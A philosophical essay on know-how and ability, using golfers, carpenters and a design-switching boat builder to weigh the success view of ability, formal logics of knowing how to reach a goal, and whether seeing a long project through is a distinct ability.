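Suppose the golfer sinks nine out of ten short putts, and the threshold for being able to sink them is eight out of ten. His share is 0.9, so he has the ability, even though he has just missed one. If each putt is independent of the others, his chance of sinking ten in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so he will miss at least once in most runs of ten. A beginner who would sink one putt in fifty has a share of 0.02, so she lacks the ability even if she happens to sink her first.

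The threshold has to vary with the task, since Pujols's success rate is excellent in baseball but would be very poor in putting. It is also unclear which situations are relevant. The golfer will succeed in a smaller share of them if we include putts in a gale, and the meaning of "ability" doesn't determine how many of those to include.

The same formula can cover specific ability if we hold more of the present situation fixed. We keep this green, this wind and this golfer's tired legs, and vary only things like the slight tremor of his hands. If he would still sink nine putts out of ten, he had the specific ability too and missed anyway. Honoré judged ability on an occasion by the result, so he would say that a golfer who tries and fails could not, in the particular sense, have sunk that putt. Austin's golfer evidently disagrees, and the success view explains why he is annoyed with himself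 and not merely with his luck, which seems to count in its favour.

But the formula counts only situations in which the agent intends to do the thing. Someone might be so frightened of spiders that she could never bring herself to try touching one, yet succeed in every situation in which she did intend to. It is odd to say that she is able to touch spiders. So the success view also needs to take into account how readily an agent can form the intention, and perhaps how well she can keep it.

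### Whether either kind of know-how entails the other

In Hornsby's example, a woman scores a bullseye with the first dart she ever throws. She probably lacks both the general and the specific ability to score bullseyes. She also lacks both kinds of know-how, because she doesn't know any way of throwing that would make her success more than a fluke. Someone can therefore succeed on one occasion without knowing how, even at that moment.

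Someone who succeeds by luck may be able to say what she did and still not know how to do it. Marina believes that she knows the password to a website and types eight letters. She gets in only because the owner is changing the security settings, and for those few minutes any eight letters will work. Marina might say that she knows a way to get in, since she got in that way. Hornsby replies that knowing how requires a reliable way, one that Marina could use on various occasions and succeed each time because she knew it. This requirement rules out Marina's method, but it may also rule out real cases of knowing how. If the owner tells a friend today's password and changes it at midnight, the friend's way of getting in can be reliable enough today even though it won't work tomorrow.

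The friend knows how to get into the site now but won't know tomorrow, so he has momentary know-how without generalised know-how. An apprentice is in a similar position if the carpenter tells him which end of a plank to start from and how finely to set the blade. He can then plane that plank properly, and knows how to, but he won't know how to plane the next one.

The entailment also fails in the other direction, since someone can know what to do in most situations without knowing what to do in this one. A carpenter with thirty years' experience may come across a tropical timber whose grain changes direction every few inches and have no idea how to plane it without tearing the surface. She still knows how to plane planks, and this generalised know-how makes it likely that she knows how to deal with any given plank, just as the golfer's record makes it likely that he will sink the next putt.

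Physical incapacity is a harder case. A pianist who breaks both arms can't play anything this month. She lacks the specific ability but seems to have lost no knowledge. If someone shows her a score, she can say which fingers she would use for each passage. She even keeps her momentary know-how on the definition given above, since she knows a way to play this piece on this piano and only her arms prevent her. She may also keep her general ability, if the relevant situations are mainly ones in which her arms have healed. So her case shows that know-how isn't the same as specific ability, but someone can accept that and still think know-how is a form of general ability.

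Stanley and Williamson mention a ski instructor who knows how to perform a complicated stunt but can't perform it herself. If she never could, she lacks even the general ability. Intellectualists often use this case to argue that know-how is not ability. But she may know how the stunt is done, and how to teach it, without knowing how to do it. Ryle thought that giving good advice was a separate accomplishment requiring extra skills of abstracting, expressing and impressing, and that a man might advise well about conduct without knowing how to behave. An instructor who is a former champion with a ruined knee surely still knows how to do the stunt, but it is less clear whether one who has only studied films of it does.

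Hornsby's example of press-ups is harder to explain away. A woman knows how to do one press-up, how to do another after it, and how to count to fifty. She has never been strong enough to do fifty in a row, and she never will be. She seems to have nothing more to learn about doing fifty press-ups, so she lacks strength, not knowledge. If that is right, some know-how doesn't require ability, general or specific, and being able to do each step doesn't guarantee being able to do the whole, even when the steps are all alike.

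### Practical knowledge as knowledge of how to act

In *Acting as a Reason*, Russell uses knowledge of this general kind to explain Anscombe's practical knowledge. "She knows what she is doing" can mean that she knows a particular action of hers is under way, or that she knows about the type of action she is performing, as a baker knows about baking bread. Most philosophers have assumed the first meaning, so they have had to explain how an agent can know, without evidence, that something is happening in the world. Russell thinks they were explaining the wrong thing, because practical knowledge is knowledge of how to perform a type of action.

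Such knowledge plays its part in a piece of practical reasoning:

1. The baker is baking bread.
2. Pouring flour is a way of baking bread.
3. So she pours flour.

The first step is the action itself, not a thought about it. The last step is a further action, which becomes part of the first action. Practical knowledge is the baker's knowledge of the second step when she uses it to get from the first step to the last. She may have learnt it from a recipe book or by watching her father, so it needs no special source. Without it she could not go on with her baking, and in that sense it produces what she does.

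If the second step is false, or true only by luck, on Russell's account she doesn't advance her baking intentionally. Similarly, if someone flips a switch on a lucky guess that it controls the light, they turn the light on by accident.

This gives a better answer about Pujols than the claim that an agent who does something intentionally must know that she is doing it. Pujols doesn't know as he swings that he is getting a hit, but he does know that swinging like that is a way to get hits, and he isn't guessing. But Russell also says that the second step can fail in particular circumstances, as when flipping a switch is not, *in these circumstances*, a way of turning on the light. If the circumstances include everything about this pitch, Pujols doesn't know whether his swing is a way to hit it. To credit him with practical knowledge, we have to describe his situation more generally, as a pitch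 of roughly this kind, so we again have to choose between momentary and generalised know-how.

Anscombe's followers may object that Russell doesn't answer their question, which was how the man at the pump can say without looking that he is pumping water. Russell treats that as a separate achievement and suggests that the man makes an easy inference from his intention, his circumstances and his own practical reasoning. This makes the man's answer less mysterious, but it means giving up Anscombe's claim that practical knowledge is itself knowledge of what is happening.

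There is also a gap between the baker's second and third steps, since a person can know that pouring flour is a way of baking bread and still pour it all over the floor. Skill fills this gap. Hornsby says it would be "a sort of magic" if someone did something intentionally merely because she had a desire and a belief. She must also be able to do it, and the ability often does more than start a movement. Someone who is able to get home from work notices her bus at the stop, walks towards it, and forms the other beliefs she needs on the way. Vashti's skill similarly explains why she notices the piece of eggshell in the bowl and can get it out. An agent's idea of what she is doing tends to come true because she has the skill to make it true and to notice when it isn't.

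Kieran Setiya thinks that an intention to do something involves a belief that one is doing it, and that know-how entitles an agent to form this belief before she has enough evidence for it. Russell objects that it can be rational to intend to dance the tango at one's wedding before knowing how, and that the intention may lead one to take lessons. He also objects that someone may know how to do either of two incompatible things and decide to do one of them. Her know-how was the same for both, so it can't be what entitles her to believe that she is doing the one she chose and not the other.

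### What a skill does not settle

Know-how is also neutral in this way outside questions about what the agent is entitled to believe. Aristotle observed that a doctor's knowledge enables him to produce disease as well as health. Something other than that knowledge has to settle which he will produce, and whether he should spend this afternoon treating a patient or digging his garden.

Ryle might object that this makes skill sound too mechanical, because the clever chess player differs from the stupid one in knowing when to apply a maxim. He also counts being prudent as a way of being intelligent, and he speaks of knowing how to conduct battles and how to behave. He is right that most skills include a sense of timing. A good carpenter knows when to stop planing and when to let timber dry for another month. But the chess player's timing serves the aim of the game, which is to checkmate her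 opponent. Her skill at chess doesn't determine whether she should start a game tonight, or abandon this one and start another.

The builder's skill is limited in the same way. She knows when a plank is thin enough and in what order to fit the frames, for any of her three designs. Her know-how extends to different kinds of timber, weather and hull, but none of this gives her work a direction from one year to the next. Her range may even have made things worse, since a builder who knew only one design could not have switched to another.

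Whether she counts as able to build a boat on the success view depends on whether we hold her choice of design fixed. She nearly always succeeds in situations where she intends to build a boat and sticks to one design, but rarely in those where she intends to build one and behaves as she usually does. Her skill with wood is the same either way, so testing it would not show whether she keeps to a design. Keeping to a design may be a further ability, or it may be a matter of commitment instead.

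## Formal definitions of knowing how to reach a goal

The boat builder knows how to carry out every step in building a boat. Whether she therefore knows how to build one depends on what "knows how" means, and some logicians have proposed definitions precise enough to settle the question by proof. They study knowing how to reach a goal, such as curing a patient or baking a cake, and leave aside activities such as swimming, along with most of Ryle's dispute with the intellectualists.

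### One sequence for every starting point

The pianist with broken arms and the woman whose first dart hits the bullseye are counterexamples to the natural definition of knowing how to reach a goal as being able to reach it. *A Logic of Knowing How* (Wang 2015) starts from two similar cases, a chef who has run out of sugar and someone who wins a lottery.

Wang deals with the chef example by making an unstated condition explicit. Someone who says she knows how to get from Taipei's airport to the city centre is assuming that the trains or taxis are running. Similarly, the chef knows how to make a cake given that he has the ingredients. To deal with the lottery example, Wang requires a way of reaching the goal that can't fail. On this definition, an agent knows how to reach a goal from a certain kind of situation if there is a single sequence of actions that always reaches it from every situation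 of that kind. Logicians call such a sequence a plan, even if nobody has decided to follow it.

In symbols, Kh(ψ, φ) means that the agent knows how to bring about φ given ψ. It is true if and only if there is a finite sequence of actions σ such that, for every state *s* in which ψ holds,

1. she can carry out σ from *s* without getting stuck at any point, and
2. φ holds in every state to which σ might lead from *s*.

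Wang's example is a floor map. You know you are at one of the places marked *p*, but not which one, and you want to reach a safe place. The moves are *r* and *u*, which we can read as "right" and "up". Moving right then up gets you to safety from any place marked *p*, whereas moving right twice, or just moving up, may fail.

A corridor with four spots in a row fits this description. Suppose you are at the first or second spot but don't know which. Only the third spot and the rooms above the second and third spots are safe. Going right twice takes you to safety from the first spot, but past it from the second. Going right and then up takes you to the room above the second spot if you started at the first, and to the room above the third if you started at the second. You therefore know how to reach safety without knowing where you are, and you don't need to find out on the way.

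The clause about getting stuck matters when an action has more than one possible outcome. If a carpenter steams a plank, it may become pliable or crack, and she can bend it only if it is pliable. "Steam it, then bend it" may work most of the time, but it doesn't give her know-how in Wang's sense, because she might be unable to bend the plank after steaming it.

This is stricter than generalised know-how, which allows for some failures and for different methods in different situations. But Wang's condition ψ can vary, so we can still compare how well people know how to do something. Wang suggests that one swimmer knows better than another how to swim if she can do it in more hostile surroundings, which means the condition she needs is weaker.

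Adding a condition can also make know-how too easy to attribute. Hornsby's woman who will never be strong enough to do fifty press-ups seems to know how to do them given enough strength. But if the model has no state in which she is that strong, Wang's definition makes this true only because any sequence of actions trivially succeeds from all such states when there are none. She would equally know how to fly, given that strength. To get a sensible result, we have to include states in which she is stronger than she will ever be and decide what she could do in them.

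### When know-how adds up

As *Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete* (2026) emphasises, Kh concerns the ability to carry out a whole sequence of actions, and not a single one. Wang's most important axiom concerns joining such sequences together:

Kh(p, r) ∧ Kh(r, q) → Kh(p, q).

If an agent knows how to get from *p* to *r* and from *r* to *q*, then she knows how to get from *p* to *q*. This is because some sequence σ leads from any *p*-state to an *r*-state without getting stuck, and some sequence η leads from any *r*-state to a *q*-state. If she carries out σ and then η, she will get from any *p*-state to a *q*-state.

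σ might lead to any *r*-state, so the argument works only because η succeeds from *every* one of them. Suppose a builder knows how to turn timber into a hull, but her method sometimes produces one that is too wide for the shed door. If she knows how to finish only hulls that fit through the door, she can't combine the two methods into a reliable way of turning timber into a finished hull. She would have to know how to make a narrow hull, or how to finish a wide one.

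The axiom also does not imply that if she knows how to reach each of two goals, she knows how to reach both together. If she has timber for only one boat, she may know how to build a dinghy and how to build a canoe without knowing how to build both. *Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone who knows how to get drunk and how to drive, but not how to drive when drunk.

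If the boat builder knows how to complete each stage from whatever the previous stage might leave her with, she knows how, in Wang's sense, to build a boat. This holds for any finite number of stages, because we can apply the axiom repeatedly.

One objection is that this credits people with too much knowledge. Areces, Fervari and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic*, point out that someone may know how to complete two stages without having worked out how to put them together. Wang acknowledges the general problem that an agent counts as knowing any good sequence within her abilities, even if she has never thought of it. Doing nothing also counts as a sequence, so the definition implies that people know how to digest their food. Wang suggests a stronger notion that excludes such cases.

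### The right lever in each room

Another of Wang's examples is a doctor whose patient has a symptom with two possible causes. One cause requires treatment *a* and then treatment *b*, the other requires *b* and then *a*, and the wrong order may kill the patient. The doctor could cure the patient if somebody told him the cause, but he doesn't know how to when he knows only the symptom.

In an even simpler case, a prisoner wakes up in one of two rooms that look exactly alike. Each room has two levers, and pulling either one locks the other.

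| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Left lever | The door opens | The door stays shut |
| Right lever | The door stays shut | The door opens |

Every room has a lever that opens the door, but no single lever works in all of them. The prisoner may have memorised the table and be certain that one of the levers in front of her would let her out. She still doesn't know how to get out, because she can't tell which room she is in and so doesn't know which lever to pull.

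Wang's definition has this result because "there is a sequence" comes before "for every state". If we reversed the order, the prisoner and the doctor would both count as knowing how. Fervari and colleagues express the difference using K for "the agent knows that" and φ(x) for "x is a way to reach the goal". The prisoner knows that there is some way to reach the goal, which is written K∃xφ(x). Know-how requires ∃xKφ(x), which means that there is a particular way the agent knows will reach the goal. The second implies the first, but not the other way round.

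Logics of agency make the same distinction with an operator for "seeing to it that" something happens. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings*, review several of these. In their notation, [α]φ means that agent α sees to it that φ, and ◇ means that something holds on at least one course of events still open at that moment. We can then compare two formulas:

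- ◇K[α]φ: some action is open to her such that, in doing it, she would know that she was bringing φ about.
- K◇[α]φ: she knows that some action open to her would bring φ about.

Only the second is true of the prisoner. Whichever lever she pulls, she won't know as she pulls it that she is opening the door.

John Horty and Eric Pacuit's definition of know-how is similar to the first formula. Hein Duijf defines it as K◇K[α]φ, which also requires the agent to know that such an action is available to her. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen show that this reduces to the first formula in Duijf's system, because he assumes that an agent has the same actions available in situations she can't tell apart. They prefer not to build that assumption into their definition, so they require the agent to know, whatever she is about to choose, that she could knowingly bring about φ.

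In their main example, two members of a bomb squad, Luther and Benji, must each cut a red or a green wire at the same moment. The right combination depends on which safety mechanisms their colleague Ethan has activated. They have lost contact with him, so they don't know how to defuse the bombs, even when one of the combinations would do it. They both cut red, and one bomb goes off. In a second version, Luther is secretly working for the terrorists and has found out what Ethan did. He cuts the same wire, but now he knows how to set off the bomb and does so knowingly. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen excuse Luther in the first version and hold him responsible in the second.

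The formula K[α]φ, for doing something knowingly, is close to the condition that many of Anscombe's followers place on all intentional action. But Ramírez Abarca and Broersen don't assume that agents always know which action they are performing. Ethan might disarm one of two detonators without being able to tell which one it was. Their formulas also concern actions that take effect at the very next moment, so they are of little use for describing a project that takes years.

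### Learning along the way

In Wang's definition, the agent must choose her whole sequence of actions before she starts, so she can't respond to what she sees along the way. But Hornsby's gardener looks at each stem before deciding where to cut. Fervari and colleagues allow for such decisions by replacing sequences with *strategies*, which assign an action to each state of information that the agent might be in. A strategy must assign the same action to situations that she can't tell apart.

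In their example, a doctor wants to cure a patient's pain but doesn't know whether the patient has a certain allergy. If the patient doesn't have it, pills will cure the pain and surgery is not an option. If the patient does, pills may do nothing, but surgery is certain to work. The doctor can test for the allergy. No fixed sequence is sure to succeed, because "test, then give pills" may leave the patient in pain and "test, then operate" may be impossible to carry out. But the doctor knows how to cure the pain, because he can run the test, give pills if it is negative and operate if it is positive. The prisoner would likewise know how to get out if she could first switch on a lamp that showed her which room she was in.

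For an agent to know how to reach a goal on this account, there must be a strategy that always ends after a finite number of steps. Wherever it might end, she must then know that she has reached the goal.

The principle about combining know-how now takes the form KhKhp → Khp. If someone knows how to get into a position where she would know how to bring *p* about, she already knows how to bring it about. This is plausible for goals, but it doesn't carry over to skills. For example, a woman who can't dance the tango may know how to find a teacher who is certain to succeed. In the logicians' sense, she already knows how to bring it about that she dances the tango at her wedding, because the lessons are part of her strategy. But we would say that she doesn't yet know how to dance it.

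*Knowing How to Plan* (Li and Wang, 2021) describes a core of logical laws shared by several such notions of a plan. *Distributed Knowing How* (Liu and Wang, 2025) extends the approach to groups whose members combine what they know and can do.

Areces and colleagues make a more radical change. They consider a baker who can mix ingredients in nine ways but doesn't realise that these sometimes give different results. She may also think that the order of adding milk and flour is irrelevant, or that opening the oven ten times is no worse than opening it once. She can carry out a sequence of actions that would produce a good cake, but she might as easily carry out one that wouldn't. So they count her as knowing how to make a good cake only if every sequence she can't tell apart from the good one also works. They also allow that she may be unaware of some sequences altogether.

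Under these conditions, knowing how to get from *p* to *r* and from *r* to *q* no longer guarantees knowing how to get from *p* to *q*. In their counterexample, action *a* leads from *p* to *r*, and action *b* leads from *r* to *q*. The agent can recognise each of these actions on its own, but she can't tell the sequence *ab* apart from a third action *c*, which doesn't lead from *p* to *q*. The guarantee holds again if her repertoire contains, for any two sets of plans that she could carry out one after the other, a set with suitably matching effects. The simplest such agent has every plan available and can tell any two apart.

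We could therefore deny that the boat builder knows how to build a boat by supposing that she can't tell "frame a hull, then plank it" apart from "frame a hull, then plank a different one". But this is hard to believe of someone so skilled. If a visitor asked her whether planks on the third hull would help the first one float, she would say no.

### Going round in circles

A walker wants to reach a village. She is at one of two crossroads, a northern and a southern one. A road connects them, and each has a road to the village. From the northern crossroads she always walks to the southern one, and from the southern one she always walks back. She is always one road away from the village but never reaches it.

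She clearly knows how to get there, even by Wang's strict standard, since taking the village road works from both crossroads. In a logic of strategic ability set out in *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015), ⟨⟨w⟩⟩Gφ means that agent *w* has a strategy that keeps φ true at all times, and ⟨⟨w⟩⟩Fφ means that she has a strategy that makes φ true at some time. The following is then true of the walker:

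⟨⟨w⟩⟩G ⟨⟨w⟩⟩F village.

She has a strategy that ensures she will always have a strategy for reaching the village. Walking back and forth is enough to ensure this, although it never takes her there.

This is why Fervari and colleagues have a second condition, which requires strategies to end. Their first condition concerns only the places where a strategy might end. Walking back and forth never ends, so without the second condition it would trivially count as a way of reaching the village or any other goal. The second condition rules out this strategy as evidence of know-how, but the walker still knows how to reach the village because she has another strategy that ends there.

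Fervari and colleagues face a similar problem in their proof that know-how can be combined. Strategies that are each sound may give different instructions for the same situation, so simply merging them may not produce a strategy that works. They therefore put the strategies in order and use each later one only for situations the earlier ones don't cover. Each of the boat builder's designs comes with a sound strategy for building a boat, but she does the reverse and lets each new strategy overrule the last.

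We can describe what she lacks by counting the stages of work that remain. Suppose each design takes ten stages and she switches to a new one after completing four. She abandons her first hull with six stages left, and the second starts again at ten. After four stages of the third, she has completed twelve in all, more than a whole boat requires, but still has six left. If every stage she completed left fewer to do than at any time before, she could not go on like this forever. The number remaining does fall with each stage she completes, but it goes back up to ten whenever she switches.

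### Small errors over many steps

Long projects can also fail because small risks accumulate. Suppose a boat takes 100 steps, each of which succeeds 99 times in 100. If the failures are independent and the builder can't repair them, her chance of completing all the steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or about 37 per cent. If each step succeeded 999 times in 1,000, her chance would be about 90 per cent.

The assumption about repair makes a large difference. If she notices every failure and can retry the step once with the same chance of success, she fails both attempts only once in 10,000 times, and her chance of finishing rises to about 99 per cent.

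Wang sets probability aside and requires certainty, so the builder in this example, whose actions each work 99 times in 100, would not know how to do even one step. We could relax the definition to require only a success rate above some threshold, as Jaster does for ability. But with a threshold of 90 per cent, she would know how to complete ten steps in a row, since her chance is just over 90 per cent, and she would know how to do an eleventh, yet she would not know how to complete all eleven, because her chance of that is just under 90 per cent. The inference from knowing how to do the steps to knowing how to do the whole therefore depends on Wang's requirement of certainty, which few real skills meet.

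Accumulated error is a different problem from the walker's. Making every step perfectly reliable raises the chance of finishing the 100 steps from 37 per cent to 100, but it doesn't help the walker, because none of her steps ever failed. Conversely, advice to stick to one design doesn't help a builder who already does so but keeps splitting planks. The boat builder with three hulls has the walker's problem, since her workmanship is not at fault.

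But the same arithmetic can apply to changes of mind. Suppose a hull takes 50 weeks, and each week there is a 5 per cent chance that the builder will drop her current design for another. Her chance of finishing a hull without switching is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. A tendency that would hardly show in a month can therefore ruin most of her projects, even though her carpentry is not the cause.

### Keeping to a strategy

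In all these logics a goal is definitely true or false in each state. This suits "the boat is afloat" better than an indeterminate end such as writing a good novel. The logics allow more flexibility about the route. Areces and colleagues mention a version in which the agent must know how to reach a goal while meeting a further condition at every intermediate stage. We could use it to require that the builder know how to reach her goal while working on only one hull. But she satisfies this too, since such a sequence is available to her and she knows how to carry it out.

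Every version requires that a good sequence or strategy be available, but none requires the agent to follow it. As *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (2018) explains, earlier logics of strategic ability made strategies *revocable*. When a formula contains one goal inside another, these logics discard the strategy chosen for the outer goal before considering the inner one. So we imagine the walker going back and forth, but at each crossroads we ask what she could do if she stopped.

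Thomas Ågotnes and colleagues introduced a variant with *irrevocable* strategies in 2007. If the walker is bound to her strategy of going back and forth, the village is no longer within her reach, because she can't take the village road while following that strategy. François Laroussinie and Nicolas Markey later allowed agents to drop some of their earlier strategies and keep others. In each case the logician stipulates whether a strategy stays in force. The boat builder has to decide for herself whether to keep to her old design whenever a new one seems better, and any reasons she has for keeping to it must come from something other than her know-how.

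## Carrying a project through as an ability of its own

The boat builder's know-how about boats doesn't make her stick to one design. But seeing a job through seems to be something people can be good or bad at in its own right. If her village wanted a new jetty, the neighbours might pass over her, even though she is their best carpenter, and ask someone known for finishing things. That person may just have another piece of ordinary know-how, like knowing how to plane or caulk, or may have something of a different kind.

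### Winch on project management

Christopher Winch, a philosopher of education, thinks the literature on know-how has mostly overlooked the ability to carry a project through. In *Education and Broad Concepts of Agency* (2022), he observes that philosophers since Ryle have discussed skill at types of task, which usually involve separate and easily identified actions, often done with the hands. He finds the same focus in Aristotle's discussion of craft. Aristotle does connect practical wisdom with running a household or a state, but on Winch's reading he doesn't explain what running one involves, apart from being virtuous.

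Winch uses "project management", for want of a better name, to mean the ability to make plans and carry them out over a fairly long period. He admits the name is somewhat misleading. He has in mind something closer to what Marx thought distinctive of human labour than to the charts and meetings the name suggests. Marx's example was that an architect, unlike a bee, has the building in his head before he puts it up.

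He also distinguishes project management from autonomy, the ability to choose one's ends in life and find means to them. Autonomy in this sense mainly concerns the course of a whole life. A woman exercises it when she decides whether to be a boat builder or a teacher. If she builds boats, she needs project management to get a particular one into the water by next summer. An army engineer who never chose to be a soldier may still be good at project management and build every bridge on time.

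The line between project management and skill is harder to draw. Winch (2013), in *Three Different Conceptions of Know‐How*, describes several levels of ability, starting with technique, such as holding and moving a carpenter's plane correctly. Skill at a task requires technique and usually also draws on character traits such as patience. "Transversal" abilities, such as planning, communicating and evaluating, can be shown through quite different skills. For example, someone may use the same planning ability to build a boat and to organise a wedding. Winch argues that these abilities rely on skills but are more than skills, because they require a further degree of attention and seriousness. Project management combines several transversal abilities over a long sequence of actions.

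This helps to identify the boat builder's trouble. She can plan a hull and evaluate a design, but whenever she evaluates the design she is working on, she finds a better one and throws out her plan. So she may have each of the abilities on Winch's list and be bad only at combining them. But he doesn't explain what combining them well would consist in, which is the part she needs.

Winch holds that project management usually has a strong social dimension. He rejects the assumption, made in much of the small literature on such abilities, that they are largely independent of other people. Communicating is one of the abilities that project management combines. On a building site, for example, the plasterers can't start until the electricians have finished, so somebody has to talk to both.

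But the boat builder works alone, and plenty of people finish boats alone, so a project doesn't always need a team. The claim is more plausible if it is about what keeps a plan in place. A builder with a client has agreed on a design and a date with somebody who will complain if either changes. Our builder would inconvenience nobody by starting again, which may be one reason she does it so easily.

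### Hadisi on practical understanding

Perhaps the builder lacks a full grasp of what she is doing, rather than an ability. In *Autonomy as Practical Understanding*, Hadisi (2024) explains self-government in terms of degrees of this grasp. He asks what would follow from *strong cognitivism*, the view that an intention simply is a cognitive state, which can accurately or inaccurately represent what the agent is doing. He doesn't defend the view itself.

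Hadisi holds that an agent controls an action to the extent that she grasps what she is doing and how. The more she controls it, the more intentional it is. A lottery winner who jumps up and down on hearing the news acts intentionally, but less so than someone who thinks it over and then resigns from her job. A few true beliefs about what one is doing are enough for merely voluntary action, but fully intentional action takes practical knowledge of a network of related actions, including which are parts of others, which are means to others, and what order they come in.

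Davidson's carbon copier is then less of a problem. He lacks one important belief but knows much else about what he is doing, so Hadisi concludes that he makes the copies intentionally to a large degree, though not fully.

He says the same about a case of pure luck, borrowed from Alfred Mele and Paul Moser. Fred can prevent a nuclear explosion only by typing a ten-digit code. He doesn't know the code, but he types the first ten digits that come into his head and gets it right. Hadisi thinks Fred prevents the explosion intentionally to some degree, because he knows what his end is and knows, for example, that a four-digit code won't do. This is hard to accept, because there are ten billion ten-digit codes and nothing Fred knows favours one over another. Hadisi is more convincing when he says we would judge Fred differently from someone who made herself a cup of tea instead, because Fred at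 least tried to save people.

Treating intentional action as a matter of degree is more useful for long projects. On Hadisi's theory, nobody needs to name the day the builder stopped building a boat. She still knows how planks make a hull and what order the work goes in. But each time she abandons a hull, she has less reason to believe the next one will float. We can say that she is building a boat less and less intentionally, while she is still planing the planks as intentionally as ever.

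Practical understanding differs from practical knowledge in two ways. Practical knowledge requires only that an action fit with the others around it. For example, someone can't fully intentionally boil water for tea while unplugging the kettle to make room for the toaster. Practical understanding requires the agent to grasp how her action fits with her actions, intentions and values as a whole. She must also grasp how these depend on one another, and so how things could and should go if some of them changed.

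Suppose I value my mental health and understand that I would be better off drinking tea than watching the news. If I run out of tea, I get off the couch and go to the shop. My understanding is *practical* because it determines how I respond when circumstances change. Hadisi says such understanding can show up in "patterns of persistence, replanning, managing resources", which would also describe Winch's project manager quite well.

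Whether the builder lacks practical understanding depends on why she keeps switching. She may think that each new design will get her a boat sooner. If so, she is wrong about how her actions serve what she values, and Hadisi says that someone who makes this sort of mistake lacks practical understanding. A friend might be able to correct her mistake just by showing her the dates on which she started each hull.

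She may instead know exactly what she loses with each switch, and be able to explain the problem to an apprentice as well as anyone, but switch anyway. Hadisi can still say that she lacks *practical* understanding, because what she grasps doesn't shape what she is disposed to do. But this is close to saying that she knows better and doesn't act on it, which we could already see from the three hulls.

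A third possibility is more awkward for Hadisi. She values a good boat, and she promptly changes her plans whenever a better design turns up. She is replanning in response to her values, but she doesn't persist. Hadisi mentions both replanning and persistence but has no rule for how much of each a person needs, and a rule may be too much to ask for. Sergio Tenenbaum treats something like a sense of this balance as a virtue, which he calls practical judgment.

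If she values finding the perfect design above all else, she may have full practical understanding and still never finish a boat. Hadisi is explaining what makes an action the agent's own, not what makes it succeed, so this is not an objection to Hadisi. But it does mean that we can't rely on practical understanding to get a project finished.

### The regress of directing skills

It is tempting to say, with Winch, that directing a project is a further ability, and to think of this ability as a skill. But skill at planning seems to need directing just as skill with a plane does. A man can spend so long improving his schedule that the work never starts, so he needs something to tell him when to stop planning. This suggests an argument:

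1. A skill serves a project only if something directs its use.
2. Whatever directs a skill is itself a skill.
3. So every skill that serves a project needs a further skill to direct it, which needs another, and so on.

If so, nobody could ever carry out a project. Ryle used his regress against the intellectualists, but this one would be a problem for those who follow him in explaining intelligent conduct by skill.

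Hadisi discusses a similar objection by Sarah Buss. If I have to do something to govern my actions, it seems that I also have to do something to govern that. He answers that knowledge and understanding are part of what it is to be an agent, and "not things that we do with our agency". He imagines scientists who control everything Mary hears but tell her only the truth, about the world and about herself. She comes to understand what she is doing without having governed how she came to understand it. Hadisi sees no reason to deny that she acts autonomously, since what the scientists have done amounts to excellent teaching.

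This answers Buss, because a state of understanding can guide an action without being another action that needs guidance. The answer works less well for a two-year project. To keep understanding what she is doing, the builder has to count the hulls, check the timber and think about how the work is going, and she can do all this at the wrong time or not at all. Hadisi allows that coming to know something and retaining the knowledge are activities. These activities may not need guidance every time, but they sometimes do.

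Small sets out a regress that runs in the opposite direction. If every means required a further means, deliberation would never lead to action, so a plan has to end in things the agent can do without more planning. Skill seems to provide these, since the builder doesn't need a plan for each stroke of the plane. This explains how planning can stop, but not how she comes to follow one plan rather than another.

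The skills may also direct one another rather than form a hierarchy. Stichter (2023) suggests that the kinds of reflection practical wisdom requires may be too varied to come from a single skill, and may come from several interrelated ones. Project management could work the same way. Evaluating shows when a plan needs to change, and planning sets aside times for evaluating, so each directs the other. Neither needs a third skill above it, so there is no regress. But two skills can direct each other badly, as the builder's do, so we still have to explain what makes them direct each other well.

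A better reply is that directing a skill needn't be a separate act. A good carpenter stops planing because she notices that the plank is thin enough. She doesn't first exercise a skill of stopping, and she doesn't decide to notice. Weatherson (2017), in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress*, argues that intelligent activity depends on intellectual skills that are connected with knowledge but not identical with it, and that people can have either without the other. A sense of which considerations matter at the moment seems to be a skill of this kind. The builder may know that a new design will delay her by months but not think of the delay while admiring the drawing. If a person with this sense thinks of the delay without deliberately trying to, the first premise fails for her skill at noticing, and the regress stops there.

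The second premise is doubtful too. Someone who is good at running projects could run many different ones, and her skill doesn't determine which she takes on. She applies it to this boat because she wants the boat or has decided to build it, and neither the want nor the decision is a skill. So the regress doesn't rule out a skill of directing projects. But anyone who answers the regress this way has to admit that skill alone doesn't organise a person's conduct.

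Schuster (2023) offers a useful test of whether directing is enough like cooking or carpentry to be a skill, although his target in *The Skill Model* is philosophers who model moral virtue on skill. He argues that ordinary skills are a helpful model of good practical reasoning only because we judge them by standards that don't depend on the agent. A good cook does much more than follow recipes, but we judge her skill at frying eggs mainly by how well her actions tend to produce a good fried egg.

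Project management passes this test fairly easily, because the jetty has to stand up and the village has to be able to afford it. Directing a whole life much less clearly has any such standard, so Winch had good reason to treat the two separately. A novelist's project, with its indeterminate end, falls in between.

### The yard manager and the joiner

A boatyard manager may be unable to plane a board straight but still order timber, hire joiners, see in March that the rigger will be away in May, and launch each boat on the agreed day. He can clearly carry a project through. He could probably get a jetty built for the village too, so this ability looks like generalised know-how with an unusually wide range.

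Winch can accept this, even though he thinks transversal abilities rely on skills, since the skills needn't be the ones the joiners use. The manager reads drawings, bargains with suppliers and runs meetings. But if he can't tell a good joint from a bad one, he has to take his foreman's word for it, and here Winch seems right that the ability depends on other people. The manager fits less well with Winch's starting point in Marx and Simone Weil, who were interested in work that brings intellectual and manual powers together.

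The case of a manager who builds boats but can't plane wood raises a small puzzle for Hadisi, who holds that if two people have the same knowledge of what they are doing, the one who knows better how to do it acts more intentionally. It would be odd if the manager built boats less intentionally than a rival who can plane wood, when neither of them ever does any planing. Hadisi could reply that the only know-how that counts is for the manager's own part of the work, such as knowing how to give instructions and place orders.

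One of his joiners does every task beautifully but couldn't organise the building of a dinghy. In Winch's terms, he has skill without project management. This shows that the two abilities are distinct, but it doesn't prove that project management is something other than know-how. A person can also plane well and be hopeless at sewing sails, though both are know-how.

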